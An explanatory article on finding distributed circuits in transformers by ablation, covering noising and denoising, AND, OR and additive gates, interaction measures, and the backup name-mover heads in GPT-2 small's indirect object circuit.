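# Finding distributed circuits in neural networks by ablation when no single component is necessary

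## Circuits, edges and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. One of its main tools is ablation, in which researchers disable part of the network and measure how much worse it does at some task. If performance drops a lot, they conclude that the part contributes to that task. A circuit consists of the parts that perform a task and the connections between them.

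Disabling one part at a time works well when the network does the job in one place, but often it doesn't. Several layers may each contribute a share, or a second route may carry the same information as the first, and then disabling any single part changes very little. To find such a circuit, researchers have to disable parts in groups and then check the result on data they did not use to choose the groups.

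### The residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers containing two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately.

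Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that most later work uses. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that runs from the bottom of the network to the top. Every component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. So the stream at any depth is a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write for layer ℓ as

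h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP in each layer add. The attention term splits further into one term per head, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and add their results separately.

The sum lets researchers cut a network one connection at a time. The input to a head in layer 5, for example, has one term for every earlier component. A researcher can change one term, such as the output of the MLP in layer 2, in that head's input and leave it intact everywhere else. The connection between that MLP and that head is called an edge. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) rewrote GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, as a graph of these edges. The graph has 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output. Every pair of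 nodes has an edge except pairs of heads in the same layer, which cannot feed each other, so there are 11,611 edges. Ablating a whole component is much less precise than cutting an edge because it changes the input to every later component that reads from it.

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing one term can change the scale of the others. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a simple rescaling for any fixed input. The separate terms are therefore a good approximation rather than an exact description.

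### Several routes to one readout

The readout is the position and layer where researchers read the answer they are studying. In a transformer, a signal can usually reach the readout by more than one path.

Suppose that an early token in a prompt holds the current state of a game, and that the answer appears at the last token. Take a very small transformer with two layers, one attention head in each, and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of such a model expands into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. There are four paths here:

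- The last token's own vector goes straight to the output, through no head at all. This path cannot carry the state, because it never moves information between positions.
- The head in layer 1 copies the state to the last position.
- The head in layer 2 copies the state to the last position.
- The head in layer 1 copies the state to some token in between, and the head in layer 2 picks it up there and carries it the rest of the way.

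Three of the four paths can deliver the state, and they run through different layers. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of heads and layers. Two layers of 12 heads each have 169 paths, because at each layer a signal can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all. Twelve such layers have about 23 trillion.

A network may not use all the paths it has. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, paths that moved information through two heads in a row contributed little, and second-layer heads acting singly mattered most. That comparison leaves out another way heads can work together, in which an earlier head changes where a later one attends. In the same model, a first-layer head marked each token with the identity of the token before it. Second-layer heads used those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, then copied whatever had followed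 it. They could not do this without the first-layer head. Because the wiring alone does not reveal which paths a trained network relies on, researchers intervene on the network to find out.

### What to put in place of a signal

Ablating a component or an edge means replacing its signal with another value. Later layers still require an input there, so the researcher has to choose the replacement.

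The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that zero ablation gave noisy results. It notes that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the output's usual average. The paper instead uses mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary. The reference prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so mean ablation removed the information about which name appeared twice and kept any information the component carried about the structure of the sentence.

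A third choice is interchange ablation, which takes the replacement from a run of the same model on a second, "corrupted" prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark, so swapping signals between them picks out the components that deal with the landmark. Swapping with an Italian version of the first prompt would instead pick out the components that deal with language. The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that registers that the answer should be a place produces the same signal in both runs, so ablating it this way has no effect. Because the choice of replacement can change which components look important, a result is hard to interpret unless the replacement is reported too.

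Researchers can swap activations between the clean and corrupted prompts in either direction. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt and replace some activations with those from the corrupted prompt, to see which replacements break the behaviour. Zero and mean ablation also disrupt a clean run. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and insert activations from the clean prompt, to see which ones restore the correct answer.

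Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising one part at a time shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors all matter. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of the head's work. By contrast, when either of two components can do the same job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer.

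### Measuring the damage

Let M be a score for the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts. The damage from ablating a set S of components or edges is the drop in that score:

D(S) = M(intact network) − M(network with S ablated)

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in the intact GPT-2 small. They found two heads that pushed against the correct name. Interfering with the direct effect of those heads on the output widened the gap, so damage measured this way can be negative.

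Raw damage is hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often divide it by the intact score to get the relative reduction, D(S) / M(intact network). In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed one bit of a written state inside the model, without changing the visible text. Their score is the share of test items on which the model's predicted next state followed from the changed state, minus the share on which it followed from the original. With the network otherwise intact, the score was 0.595, or roughly 80 percent of items against 20. Cutting a single attention edge in layer 22, from the token holding the current state to the readout for the next state, lowered the score to 0.035, a relative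 reduction of about 94 percent.

D(S) = 0.595 − 0.035 = 0.560

relative reduction = 0.560 / 0.595 = 0.94, or 94 percent

The ratio makes sense only if the score is zero when the behaviour is absent. If Shih and colleagues had scored the same ablation by the share of items that followed the changed state, that share would have fallen from about 0.80 to about 0.52, a relative reduction of only 35 percent, even though guessing would give 0.50. The ratio can also exceed 100 percent. On a second set of test items, the score fell from 0.525 to −0.050, a reduction of 110 percent, because the model now slightly favoured the original state.

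### Necessary, sufficient, faithful, complete, minimal

A component is necessary if ablating it alone destroys the behaviour. A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. Both properties come in degrees, and Barez and colleagues define a score for each. Their necessity score is the relative reduction. Their sufficiency score is the score that remains after ablating everything outside the set, divided by the intact score.

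Wang and colleagues introduced three further terms for judging a proposed circuit as a whole. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full network, which is sufficiency measured against the original. It is complete if it contains every part the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts.

A toy network helps to separate these easily confused concepts. Components A and B sit in different layers, and each copies the current state to the readout. The network gives the right answer as long as at least one copy reaches the readout. Component C handles punctuation. The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

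| Components ablated | Score | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C, leaving only A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

The circuit of A and B is sufficient, although neither part is necessary. It is also faithful, complete and minimal. Adding C would leave it faithful and complete but no longer minimal. A alone is smaller and also faithful, but it is incomplete because it leaves out B, the spare route.

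A faithfulness test will never expose that omission. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same structure, with two identical paths that are each sufficient, and observe that a search that rewards small circuits favours dropping one of them. They test completeness by removing the proposed circuit from the network and checking that the behaviour disappears. If the proposed circuit is A alone, the score stays at 1 after the removal, so the circuit fails the test. Wang and colleagues set a more demanding standard, which is that the circuit and the full network should respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. The one-component circuit fails this test too, because removing A takes its score to 0 and leaves the full network at 1.

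Li and colleagues describe the model as a graph, in which a sufficient set of edges contains a path from input to output, whereas a set whose removal destroys the behaviour has to cut every path. They searched for such a cut in GPT-2 small, hoping to stop it from continuing toxic text, and found 12 edges out of 11,611. Cutting these few edges had a real effect, lowering the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts from about 0.45 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the behaviour survived.

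Partial results like this are common. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. They add that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve because many behaviours have redundant pathways.

### When every single ablation does little

Researchers looking for a circuit usually begin by ablating candidates one at a time and ranking them by the damage this causes. Shih and colleagues ran this scan on the same 38 candidates in two versions of their task, which differ in the rule for combining moves. In one version, ablating the layer-22 edge removed 94 percent, and no other candidate removed more than 15 percent. In the other version, the same edge ranked first again but removed only 24 percent.

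A list of small numbers like the second one has at least three possible explanations. The circuit may be spread out. If ten components each carry a tenth of the signal, ablating any one of them removes only 10 percent. The network may also have spare routes, like A and B above, where ablating either one alone removes none of the signal although the pair carries all of it. Finally, the list may leave out the edges that carry the signal. For example, a list of only the edges from the state token to the readout would miss a route that passes through a token in between.

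Adding up the damage from separate ablations helps only with the first explanation, where the total comes close to the whole effect. The total is zero when there are perfect spare routes, and also when the candidates have nothing to do with the task. Researchers have to ablate several candidates at once to tell these two cases apart. Even if the joint ablation does no damage, there may be another spare route outside the list of candidates.

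## How the effects of several components combine

When researchers ablate two components together, the damage may be equal to, greater than or less than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. The result depends on how a later part of the network combines the two components' signals. For some ways of combining them, the effect of ablating both can't be predicted from the effects of ablating each one alone.

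### AND, OR and additive gates

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate, each with two or more senders feeding one receiver. An AND gate works only if every sender's signal arrives, and an OR gate works if at least one does. In an additive gate, or ADDER, every sender contributes its own share of the output.

They built all three in a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads, which we call A and B. Each head outputs a fixed number, and the receiver applies a function m to the sum x of the two numbers. The function uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

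- In the AND gate, each head outputs 1 and m(x) = ReLU(x − 1). The result is 1 when both heads are active and 0 otherwise.
- In the OR gate, each head outputs 1 and m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The result is 1 when at least one head is active.
- In the additive gate, A outputs 1, B outputs 1.5 and m(x) = ReLU(x). The result is 2.5 when both heads are active.

Ablating a head here means setting its output to zero. The last two columns of the table show the gain from restoring one head after both have been ablated.

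| Gate | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Gain from restoring A | Gain from restoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The additive gate is the only one where the effects of ablating each head alone add up to the effect of ablating both. For the OR gate, the individual effects add up to 0, although ablating both heads lowers the output by 1. For the AND gate, they add up to 2, because ablating either head removes the whole output.

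### What noising and denoising recover

The damage columns correspond to noising and the restoration columns to denoising. Chen and colleagues derive a general rule from such cases. Both methods recover every branch of the additive gates, but only noising recovers every branch of the AND gates, and only denoising recovers every branch of the OR gates.

Noising can miss one or both branches of an OR gate, depending on the search method. Some methods test edges in turn and leave each harmless ablation in place. If such a method tests A first, it discards A because ablating it does no damage. Ablating B then destroys the output, so the method keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Other methods estimate each edge's effect with all the other edges intact, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. These methods find neither branch.

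Running both kinds of search lets researchers sort edges by gate type. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to additive gates. If one search returns many more edges than the other, additive edges end up in the wrong class, so Chen and colleagues made both searches return about the same number. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

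The gates also determine which edges a small circuit can leave out. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness keeps every edge of the AND and additive gates, but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes Chen and colleagues' removal test for completeness keeps every edge of the OR and additive gates, but only one edge of each AND gate. One edge is enough there because removing it disables the AND gate.

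An example circuit has six edges. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate B1, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate B2, and B1 and B2 feed an additive gate C that produces the output. A circuit that leaves out the edge from A4 to B2 still reproduces the output perfectly.

The removal test does not always detect this omission. The completeness rule treats each gate separately, as though its receiver fed the output directly. In the six-edge example, removing the circuit also removes the two edges into C, which turns off the output whether or not the circuit included A4. Wang and colleagues' stricter standard detects the omission by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full network. Removing the edge from A3 eliminates B2's contribution in the circuit but not in the full network.

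A circuit needs only one branch of an OR gate to be faithful, so repeated searches can return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which the resulting circuits disagreed. One method trains a mask to choose which edges to keep. At 1,000 edges on the names task, the circuits it found with noising alone differed from one another by about 90 more edges, on average, than those it found by combining noising with denoising. The circuits from the combined searches were no more faithful, as expected if one branch is enough.

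### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the failure of single ablations to an older problem in the philosophy of causation.

1. Ablation experiments rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973. On this theory, an event E depends on C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Researchers who ablate a component and watch the output are checking for this kind of dependence.
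2. The check fails when an effect has several causes that are each enough by themselves. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so it depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination.
3. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy. Researchers can prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance.
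4. A search that ablates one component at a time will therefore miss real causes, and its results do not reveal how many it has missed or of what kind.

The third step has the weakest support. Pruning shows that a network can do without some of its parts, but two components act like the two rocks only if they deliver the same signal to the same place at the same time. Mueller accepts that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small come closer, but that model is small by current standards.

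One objection to the argument is that causes in a neural network come in degrees, whereas the bottle either breaks or doesn't. Mueller replies with an example of two neurons that feed a third, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone pushes the response almost to its ceiling, so ablating one of them lowers it only slightly, and a search that excludes effects below some threshold discards both. Another objection is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller answers that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would disproportionately miss the components that encode the more redundant kinds.

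Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock never touches the bottle, but would have broken it if Suzy had missed. This is called preemption, and it is known to happen in language models, where one component does the job and another takes over when researchers ablate the first. The term is not used consistently. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses "preemption" for the case where both rocks hit at the same time.

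According to Mueller, a single ablation detects the active component in a case of preemption but misses the backup. In the bottle example it would detect neither, because the bottle breaks either way. In practice the active component is detectable because backups usually restore only part of the loss, about 70 percent in a measurement cited by Heimersheim and Nanda. If the active component A contributes 1 and the backup B restores 0.7 of it, then ablating A alone gives D(A) = 0.3, ablating B alone gives D(B) = 0, and ablating both gives D(A,B) = 1.

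Denoising recovers both branches of an ordinary OR gate, but it would miss this backup because it inserts B's output from the clean run, where B was inactive. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. A dormant backup may differ from an irrelevant component only after the primary component is ablated. Before that, the two can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect (zero), so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart.

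### The pairwise interaction

The interaction between two components is their joint damage minus the sum of their separate damages:

I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

I(A,B) is +1 for the OR gate above, −1 for the AND gate, 0 for the additive gate and +0.7 for the partial backup. D(A,B) − D(A) is the extra damage from ablating B when A is already gone, so I(A,B) is how much more damage ablating B does when A is gone than when A is intact. The formula is symmetric, so the same is true with A and B swapped.

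Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found both signs among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small. Their prompts give the year an event began and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. They measured the model's average raw score for valid endings minus its average for invalid ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107.

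I(MLP 1, MLP 2) = 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216

The two MLPs partly compensate for each other, and ablating them separately misses about a fifth of the damage caused by ablating both. The interaction between MLP 0 and MLP 1 was −0.286, as expected if MLP 1 processes MLP 0's output.

The interaction also depends on the score. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and the rest of the network subtracts 1. The margin is 3 with both heads, 1 with one head and −1 with neither. If the score is the margin, ablating either head does damage of 2 and ablating both does damage of 4, so the interaction is 0. If the score is whether the model answers correctly, the damages are 0, 0 and 1, and the same two heads look like an OR gate. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that handles images and text. Ablating 21 heads together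 flipped a set of answers. For 85.5 percent of those answers, ablating any one head was not enough to cause the flip, although single ablations still reduced the margin. A score that only counts right answers can therefore suggest spare routes where the contributions simply add up.

### Three or more components

The definition extends to larger sets by inclusion and exclusion, which adds and subtracts the damages of all the smaller sets in turn. For three components it is

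I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

For any set T, the general formula is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R)

The sum runs over every subset R of T, |T| is the number of components in T, and the damage of the empty set is 0. For a single component, the formula gives the damage from ablating it alone. Gong and colleagues use the same construction in reverse, writing the joint effect of ablating a set as the sum of the terms for all its non-empty subsets.

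In an OR gate with three branches, any one branch is enough to produce the output. Ablating one or two branches does no damage because at least one remains, but ablating all three destroys the output. Every pairwise interaction is therefore 0 − 0 − 0 = 0, while the three-way interaction is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. A researcher who ablated only each component alone and every pair would get the same zeros as for three irrelevant components.

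The table compares this gate with three other arrangements of three components.

| Arrangement | Damage from one | Damage from two | Damage from all three | Pairwise interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| All three are needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Each adds 1 to the output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

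For a pair of components, a positive interaction indicates spare routes and a negative one indicates dependence. This rule works only for pairs. The three-way interaction is +1 for both the OR gate and the AND gate, so its sign can't distinguish them without the lower-order terms.

Ablating every possible set of components would show how their effects combine, but the number of sets grows too fast with the number of components. The 38 candidates that Shih and colleagues scanned form 703 pairs, 8,436 triples and about 275 billion sets in all. Practical searches can test only a small selection.

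Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give a counterpart to the three-way OR gate in which they restore inputs instead of ablating components. Their model computes parity, which is whether three random bits contain an odd number of ones. Random values replace any missing bits. Restoring one or two bits leaves accuracy at chance, and the model gives the right answer reliably only when all three are restored. They prove that the usual pairwise scores fail here, either because they are zero for every pair or because they spread the three-way effect over the pairs as misleading values of plus or minus a quarter.

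### What a single noising experiment measures

A component can interact with the rest of the network as well as with one chosen partner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the result of noising a single component already includes its interaction with the rest of the network.

A component adds its output to the residual stream, where it joins signals that did not pass through the component. These signals include everything that earlier components wrote there and, for an attention head, the output of the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the routes these signals take the bypass. The component and its bypass can each carry a clean or a corrupted signal, so there are four possible runs. Let Y be the score, with the component's state written first and the bypass's state second.

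noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

denoising effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

INT = noising effect − denoising effect

The denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect because the bypass stays corrupted throughout, so any change has to come through the component. The noising effect is the pure effect plus INT, the interaction between the component and its bypass. In the OR gate, with B as A's bypass, denoising A has an effect of 1 and INT is −1. The two cancel, so noising A has an effect of 0. In the AND gate, the pure effect is 0 and INT is +1, so the noising effect is 1.

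INT disappears when the later part of the network is affine, which means that its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. Let h be the component's signal and r the bypass's, so that the residual stream carries h + r. With weights w and a constant c, the score is

Y = c + w·(h + r)

Replacing h with a corrupted value h′ changes the score by w·(h − h′) regardless of r, so noising and denoising give the same result.

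An interaction therefore requires a bend in the later computation. The toy gates show how the direction of the bend matters. As the sum x goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the OR gate's output rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, while the AND gate's output stays at 0 and then rises to 1. In both gates

INT = m(2) − 2m(1) + m(0)

which gives −1 for OR and +1 for AND. A response that levels off, like the one in Mueller's example of the two neurons, makes the senders partly interchangeable. A response with a threshold makes them depend on each other.

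For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of INT is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's signal moves between the two prompts, how far the bypass's signal moves, and the maximum curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore small when the prompts barely differ. In GPT-2 small, they ranked all the attention heads once by noising and once by denoising, then compared the rankings. On a grammar task whose prompts differ in a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996, where 1 means identical rankings. On the names task, with every name replaced, it was 0.509. On the task about years, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. A small INT can result from the choice of prompts, so it does not show that the network lacks spare routes.

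The same theory casts doubt on the common practice of testing circuit-finding methods on networks whose circuits are known in advance. Tracr, a compiler, produces such networks by translating short programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of a benchmark called InterpBench. In 99 of them, its size was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

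This happens because Tracr gives each program variable a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if some operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts. Most of these programs therefore cannot show whether a method overlooks spare routes, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the method will find the whole circuit in a trained language model.

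### Opposite signs for the same gate

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define the cross-interaction among components ablated together. For a pair, it equals I(A,B). Its sign is opposite to that of INT for the same gate.

| Quantity | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| I(A,B), or cross-interaction | −1 | +1 |
| INT of A, with B as its bypass | +1 | −1 |

I(A,B) and INT have opposite signs because they subtract in opposite orders. I(A,B) is how much larger A's effect is when B is gone than when B is intact, and INT is how much larger it is when B is intact than when B is gone. The sign also flips when researchers restore components instead of ablating them. If both components start ablated, restoring A gains D(A,B) − D(B), restoring B gains D(A,B) − D(A), and restoring both gains D(A,B). The joint gain minus the two separate gains is therefore −I(A,B). With spare routes, ablating both components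 does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, but restoring both gains less than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone.

Papers also use the terms differently, which adds to the confusion. Aghilar and colleagues use "synergy" for components that depend on each other, so an AND gate has positive synergy and an OR gate counts as redundancy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) use "synergy" for any difference between a nonlinear function's output for a sum of signals and the sum of its outputs for the separate signals. Their definition covers both gates. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats joint damage greater than the sum of the individual damages as the mark of redundancy, as with an OR gate.

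*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a network that classifies sprays of particles, interprets joint damage below the sum of the separate damages as redundancy. Its numbers do not look like redundancy, however. For one pair of heads in the first layer, the separate damages added up to 2.244, so ablating at least one of the heads alone must have done 1.122 or more of damage. Ablating both did only 0.732. If either head could have stood in for the other, ablating just one would have done little damage.

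## Backup heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit

The best documented backup mechanisms in a language model are in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while studying how the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". When they disabled the three attention heads that supply the answer, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. Three groups of researchers measured the same heads again in 2026. Their results confirm that the backup mechanisms exist, but also show that the eight heads known as backups behave quite differently from one another.

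### The task and the circuit

The person who receives something in a sentence is its indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of the prompts. The score is again the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right name (Mary) minus its raw score for the wrong one (John).

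A model can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that carry out these steps. In the table, L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one |
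| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" in the same way, but lower its score |
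| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Raise the margin when the name movers are gone |

The duplicate token heads and the induction heads use different mechanisms to signal, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry that signal to the last position, where it stops the name movers from attending to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that instead.

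To test whether name movers copy, Wang and colleagues ran names through each head's weights and measured how often the same name was among the top five output tokens. The rate was above 95 percent for each of the three name movers and below 20 percent for an average head. To test whether the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on prompts where the two names had swapped roles. The margin of "Mary" over "John" went from 3.55 to −3.16, which gave "John" a lead almost as large as the one "Mary" had before.

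The circuit contains no MLPs, although the task depends on them. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together lowered the margin to −1.1. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs contribute.

### How group knockouts revealed the backups

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring each head's direct effect on the output. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's contribution to the output layer with its contribution from a prompt with three unrelated names. They held all the other heads at their normal values so that no later head could react to the change. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 had the largest positive direct effects.

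Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing, so the researchers checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three known name movers together, expecting the model to fail, but the margin fell by only 5 percent. When they measured the direct effects again with those heads still ablated, heads that previously had small effects now had the largest. They suspected that the model could cope with missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

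They chose as backups the eight heads outside the existing groups that had a direct effect above 2 percent in this second measurement. They called this choice arbitrary, and the eight heads behave differently from one another. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 resemble the name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 mostly copies "John", the wrong answer, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes against that name.

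A test of faithfulness would have missed all eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler 13-head circuit that had no backups or negative name movers. With all other heads ablated, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's margin of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. But when the researchers removed the same heads from the 13-head circuit and the full model, either a whole group or a random set, the full model did much better because it still had its spare routes. The 26-head circuit passed both tests but failed a third, in which the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin, so even the circuit with the backups is incomplete.

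In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the 26-head circuit running and removed name movers and backups one after another. Each row of the table adds one head to those already removed.

| Next head removed | Group | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.62 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.26 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 1.91 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 2.11 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 1.88 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 1.65 |
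| L10H2 | Backup | 1.49 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 1.37 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 0.95 |
| L9H7 | Backup | 0.81 |

The starting margin is lower than the 3.10 implied by the comparison with the full model, so the change at each step is more informative than the absolute values. Removing the third name mover raised the margin. Removing the six backups then lowered it by two and a half times as much as removing the three name movers had. The backups were removed last, when few other heads remained to compensate for them, so the larger drop does not mean they are more important.

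### Joint damage in the 2026 measurements

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockouts on prompts from a single sentence template, using zero ablation. The intact model's margin on these prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group looks important when the other is intact. Even a researcher who removed all three name movers together, having correctly guessed that they share a job, would see the margin fall by only 11 percent. The interaction between the two groups, treating each as a single component, is

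I(name movers, backups) = 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72

Removing the backup heads reduces performance by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are gone. Spare routes should produce a positive interaction of this size.

Even so, removing all eleven heads left about half the margin, and the model still chose the right name in 71 percent of cases. Other parts of the network must therefore also contribute to the margin for "Mary".

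Gong and colleagues traced some of this by measuring how much each head's own output added to the margin before and after they removed the name movers.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | Direct contribution, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

After the knockout, the backups' contribution to the margin roughly tripled, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads together went from lowering the margin to raising it, a gain of 1.16. Much of this gain probably comes from the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had noticed that these heads lowered the margin less after the knockout, and that one of them, L10H7, began to raise it. On this evidence, the eight backups account for about half of the compensation.

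To test whether the model depends on the backups' larger contribution, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing the backups entirely, instead of holding their outputs fixed, lowers it by 1.02, so a little over half of their importance comes from their response to the knockout. The rest comes from what they already contributed in the intact model.

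The backups also respond gradually, starting before all the name movers are gone. With all the name movers present, ablating one backup caused an average drop of 0.046. The drop grew to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three name movers removed.

### Why the main name mover looks unimportant

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one normal prompt and one with the same template but three unrelated names. They noised and denoised each head. The difference between the two effects is again INT, the head's interaction with the rest of the network.

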